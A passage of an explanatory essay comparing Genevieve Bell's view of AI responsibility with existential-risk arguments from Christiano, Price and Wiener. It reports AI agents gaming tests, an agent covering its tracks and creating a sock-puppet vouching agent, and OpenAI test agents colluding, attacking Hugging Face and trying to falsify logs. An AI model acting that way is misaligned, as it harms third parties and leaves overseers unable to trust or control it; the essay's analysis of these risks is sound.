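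She told Seriously Social that the traps were safe for people and fish, that they worked with the river, and that their users took only what they needed. From this she drew the three words she applies to AI: safe, sustainable and responsible. She also said that people built the traps 40,000 years ago, but nobody has established that date. Sea Gardens estimates that they are about 3,000 years old. Global Voices' *Australia’s Brewarrina fish traps may be the oldest human construction* (2026) reports claims from 1,000 to 40,000 years, none of them scientifically verified. Bell acknowledged the debate in *Touching the future*. Her argument works at any of these ages, since even 1,000 years is far longer than any computer system has lasted.

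The traps lasted because people looked after them and had rules, which a regional Aboriginal body quoted by Global Voices calls the "Aboriginal Lore governing their use". The users lived beside the river and would have gone hungry if they had ruined it, whereas the owner of an AI system may be on another continent and suffer nothing when it fails. Outsiders did much of the damage to the traps by taking stones for buildings and clearing a way for paddle steamers.

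Bell includes electricity use in sustainability, and her figures for it changed greatly. In the army speech she said that about 10% of the world's energy went to server farms. *Touching the future* cited a 2018 article in *Nature* that put data centres at 1% of global electricity demand. Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the first figure was roughly 50 times too high. The concern has since become more pressing. The International Energy Agency put data centres at about 1.5% of world electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. Bell also raised a more local problem for the army, that of running deep learning off a truck battery.

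### The 2023 report on generative AI

In March 2023 Bell helped to advise the Australian government on generative AI, which produces text, images and other material and is not housed in a machine such as a lift or truck. The Australian Council of Learned Academies convened the work, and Bell was one of four lead authors. The *Rapid Response Information Report*, by Bell, Burgess and colleagues, covers the opportunities and risks over the next two, five and ten years, and what other advanced economies had done since the launch of ChatGPT.

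The report has a table of the stages in generative AI's life cycle and identifies points at which governments and others could intervene. This is close to Bell's idea of responsibility from design to decommissioning. Bell and her colleagues also warned that a few large technology companies, most of them American, controlled the resources needed to build generative AI models, which left Australia exposed. They made no policy recommendations.

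Their account of what the models could do is now out of date, and one detail was doubtful even then. They wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's new model, would have 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), but said in a footnote that its size was unknown. Their warning about concentration has held up much better than that figure.

### Do the questions bind anyone?

Nobody has to answer Bell's questions, and a company can answer them badly and carry on. There is little evidence that her programme has changed anything in practice. She told Thriving on Overload in 2023 that the school's master's course took only about 15 to 20 students a year. Partnership on AI's *Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Innovation Institute (3A Institute)* lists the institute as a partner, but membership is not evidence of results. Graduates may well have taken the questions into companies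 and government departments, but no independent evaluation appears to have traced a changed product, standard or law to them.

Bell did suggest one way to get the questions answered. She asked the army how it would write the tender for a successor to the Hawkei, its light armoured vehicle, if the new vehicle came with software that made strategic choices. She asked whose data had trained the software and whose strategy it would follow. A government that puts such questions in a contract can refuse to buy from a supplier who won't answer them.

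Australia's general rules have moved towards Bell's view that existing law already covers much of AI, though nothing shows that she caused this. In September 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, alongside a voluntary safety standard. In the National AI Plan of December 2025 it stepped back from the mandatory rules and chose to rely on existing laws and regulators. The month before, it had announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and advise those regulators. The institute can help with the training Bell asked for, but it doesn't enforce the law.

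Privacy law has changed more directly. Parliament amended it in 2024 so that, from 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs use personal information to make decisions that significantly affect people. The rule could cover an automated pay tool. It probably wouldn't cover a lift's scheduling software, so a tenant left waiting on a quiet floor would have to complain to the landlord or, if a disability was involved, use discrimination law.

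## Where does Bell differ from people who put existential risk first?

Bell studies AI systems already in use, while people who put existential risk first study what a much more capable AI might do if its goals turn out wrong. Both could be right about their own subject, so they disagree mainly about how much attention a possible catastrophe deserves compared with harm that is already happening.

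### The case for putting existential risk first

The best-known version of the case for putting existential risk first is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no reasons. The Center wanted it to open up discussion and show how many experts were already worried.

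The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Managers overruled them and seven people died. For a technology that might kill everyone, he suggests, as a very rough guide, that we accept no more risk than in commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Bell has distinguished what might happen from what is going to happen, but under Price's rule, the fact that a catastrophe might happen is enough to justify precautions.

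In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano tried to explain how an AI could cause a disaster, which Price's rule doesn't do. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and make the decisions, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip".

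His argument, put together from press reports of the lectures, runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a model by rewarding it for high scores.
2. A high score is not the same as real help, because a model can also get one by pleasing or fooling whoever is grading it.
3. As models become more capable, they learn to game the grading.
4. Models can notice that they are in a test and change their behaviour, so good test results are less reassuring.
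5. If models come to outperform the people checking them, those people may not be able to tell what the models are pursuing, or to stop them.

The journalist Field (2026) paraphrases Christiano's first three steps in *'Sock puppets'*. Gibbs (2026) quotes him directly on the fourth in Newsweek's *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. Field also reports an example Christiano gave from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the people who maintained the code got in its way, the agent covered its tracks and set up a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for it.

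This argument doesn't depend on fiction. A person who had never heard of *Frankenstein* could check whether models cheat on tests, so Bell's history of scary stories gives no reason to reject the argument. Its weakest step is the last one, from models that cheat on tests, which researchers have observed, to models that take power and keep it.

Christiano's odds are also one expert's judgement. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Other experts think both numbers are far too high, but a critic who accepts Price's rule has to show that they are too high by a factor of many thousands.

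Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight lawsuits over AI training, shares Bell's distrust of stories about robot takeover but still worries about alignment. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) complains that science-fiction scenarios are "primarily a vessel for fear" and don't lead to realistic policy. Yet in 2024 he had predicted that an AI catastrophe was much more likely to come from a failure of alignment than from a malignant machine.

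### Four differences

Bell doesn't appear to have debated an alignment researcher in public. The comparison below is therefore an inference from what she and Christiano have said separately, and others who put existential risk first would differ on the details.

| | Bell | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| What is studied | A system in use, with its owner, users and surroundings | A model, its training and the goals it acquires |
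| Evidence | History, fieldwork and everyday examples | Trends in capability and tests of models |
| Time horizon | The present and the whole life of a system | Mostly the next three years |
| Remedy | Questions about purpose and responsibility, training, and law | A pause, better security and research on alignment |

Bell and Christiano each miss something because of what they choose to study. When Bell asks what a system may do and who can override it, she assumes that somebody can set limits and enforce them. Christiano worries about a system that gets around its limits, but an account of a model's goals doesn't explain why a company released it or who bears the consequences when it does harm. He does give some attention to institutions. He told Patel, as Bell could have, that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

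The history Bell draws on helps show how societies dealt with earlier machines, but it is less help with a machine that can make plans. People who put existential risk first rely on tests that examine such machines directly, but in an artificial setting, and a model that recognises the setting may behave differently outside it.

Christiano sees a serious risk within six to 12 months, while Bell thinks in centuries and takes ancient fish traps as her model of a good technical system. People often describe the dispute as present harm against a distant future, which is now out of date.

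The remedies differ most in speed. Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think they should stop that right now". Without a pause, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong. If he is right, Bell's approach of training a small class of students each year would be far too slow. But a pause needs people with the authority to order it and the knowledge to check that companies comply, and Bell wants to train such people.

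### Wiener's warning

Bell's school revived Norbert Wiener's word, cybernetics, but alignment researchers can claim him too. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered machines that act too fast for people to step in. He wrote that anyone who uses one needs to make certain its purpose is the one "which we really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from a war game. If the game's rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed. Christiano is making much the same complaint about scores 66 years later.

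Wiener also took the idea of a machine takeover seriously. He had seen checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of learning, could beat the people who wrote them. He thought this showed that a machine could escape its maker's complete control. He objected to people who had "pooh-poohed" the danger and flatly contradicted the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might rule us. This is awkward for Bell, who has sometimes made light of the same prediction.

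But Wiener also supports her view that people are part of the system. He argued that an off switch is not enough if nobody has the information to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are. Controlling a machine therefore depends on what its operators can see and how fast they can react, as well as on the machine's goals.

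Wiener used old stories to make his case, among them the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom won't stop fetching water, and "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. In both, magic does exactly what someone asked for. Wiener was explaining a mechanism, and his bottle factory example showed that it didn't require magic. Bell mostly treats such stories as the source of a fear, but they can also be a convenient way to explain a danger that there are other reasons to believe in.

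The two sides also have some common ground in practical work. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harm AI does now could make other existential risks worse. If so, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to work on the problems Bell raises.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, didn't ask anyone to choose between that risk and present harms. It wrote in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it was crucial to address the harm people were already feeling. Critics reply that this is easy to say, and that governments and researchers have to choose anyway.

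In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the most careful version of this reply. All four are AI researchers, and one is a vice president at Google. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics can't study every risk at once. They add that rules written for superintelligence may get in the way of other aims. Restricting the open release of models, for example, might make it harder to prevent monopolies or to find out how a system works. They would keep some research on existential risk but not make it a global priority.

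Much of their case depends on extinction being very unlikely. They argue that AI needs people to run its power plants and chip factories, so fully automating the economy would take long enough to give us many chances to step in. Christiano's scenario leaves much less time for that. If his odds are even roughly right, limited money and attention are a reason to spend more of both on the risk of takeover.

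In his Noema essay on the politics of superintelligence, James O'Sullivan notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but put its most forceful obligations on the developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. He also says that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through rational calculation, influenced what researchers study by putting significant money into AI safety. His examples show where some of the effort went, but not that present harms would otherwise have received it. The European Union's AI Act, which he also discusses, tries to regulate both present harms and extreme risks.

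According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but a committee accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

The best direct evidence is about the public and comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons in total. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was, or how great the impact would be. The last experiment used all three measures.

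The doom headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. People rated those harms as more likely than a catastrophe whichever headlines they had seen.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the doom headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. It was probably due to chance, but the article's title makes a slightly stronger claim than the data support.

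The experiments also can't settle Richards and colleagues' argument, because a person can rate two dangers highly at once, while a minister with one slot for a bill has to choose. Seeing five headlines is also different from seeing years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the result as evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Hoes herself qualifies the finding in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

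Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have failed to produce lasting public involvement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners whose main worry is extinction might therefore do better to start with the kind of example Bell uses.

Warnings about existential risk therefore seem unlikely to distract the public, and no one has shown that they distract governments or funders. To test whether they do, someone would have to trace budgets, staff and legislation over several years and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

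### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two people from the evaluator METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

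Someone with Christiano's concerns would see this as a loss of control. The agents were trying to pass their test, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but went ahead, and they also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Developers had rewarded success at tasks, and the agents pursued the score at the expense of what the developers wanted.

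Someone with Bell's concerns would examine OpenAI's conduct. Many of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had impossible tasks because of an oversight by the test's designers. The agents were also poorly isolated because they shared software that wasn't built to keep its users apart. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. An investigator guided by Bell's questions would ask who noticed, who could have stopped the agents, and why nobody did so sooner.

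METR couldn't answer those questions. Its agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not whether the company's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says any removal important to the conclusions is noted there. We therefore know much more about the agents' thinking than about their supervisors'.

The two readings are compatible. OpenAI's mistakes gave the agents the opportunity, and the agents' training probably helps explain why they took it. Stronger isolation might have prevented this attack, but engineers have to expect agents to look for gaps and for each other in order to build it. Bell's example of lifts is a poor guide here because lift controllers don't work together to cheat, as these agents did.

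The incident was a long way from takeover. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They also weren't especially well informed. They had a working cheat within hours but expected a further check to catch them, and as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

### A position between the two

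Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take something from each side in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit how fast that happens. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, two of them had already rejected the idea of AI as something like a separate species.

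Kapoor and colleagues chart people by two questions: whether they take AI's potential seriously, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives answer yes to the first and no to the second, expecting superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics give the same answers, and concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people recognize the obstacles but want to protect existing jobs and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both questions, and want institutions to be reformed as well as defended.

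They don't mention Bell, but her views are probably close to theirs. She compares AI to the steam engine, which suggests she thinks it is important, and she wants new kinds of engineers and new laws. They are more interested than she is in how capable the models are becoming. They plan to measure whether AI can automate AI research, which might lead to very rapid improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that agents wrote. They see this as part of a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved fast.

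Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as one defence among several and say that the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover. Resilience is useful whoever is right about takeover. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI that nobody controls. But if Christiano is right that AI systems could soon outmatch a government, well-prepared hospitals won't be enough, and there may not be time to prepare many.
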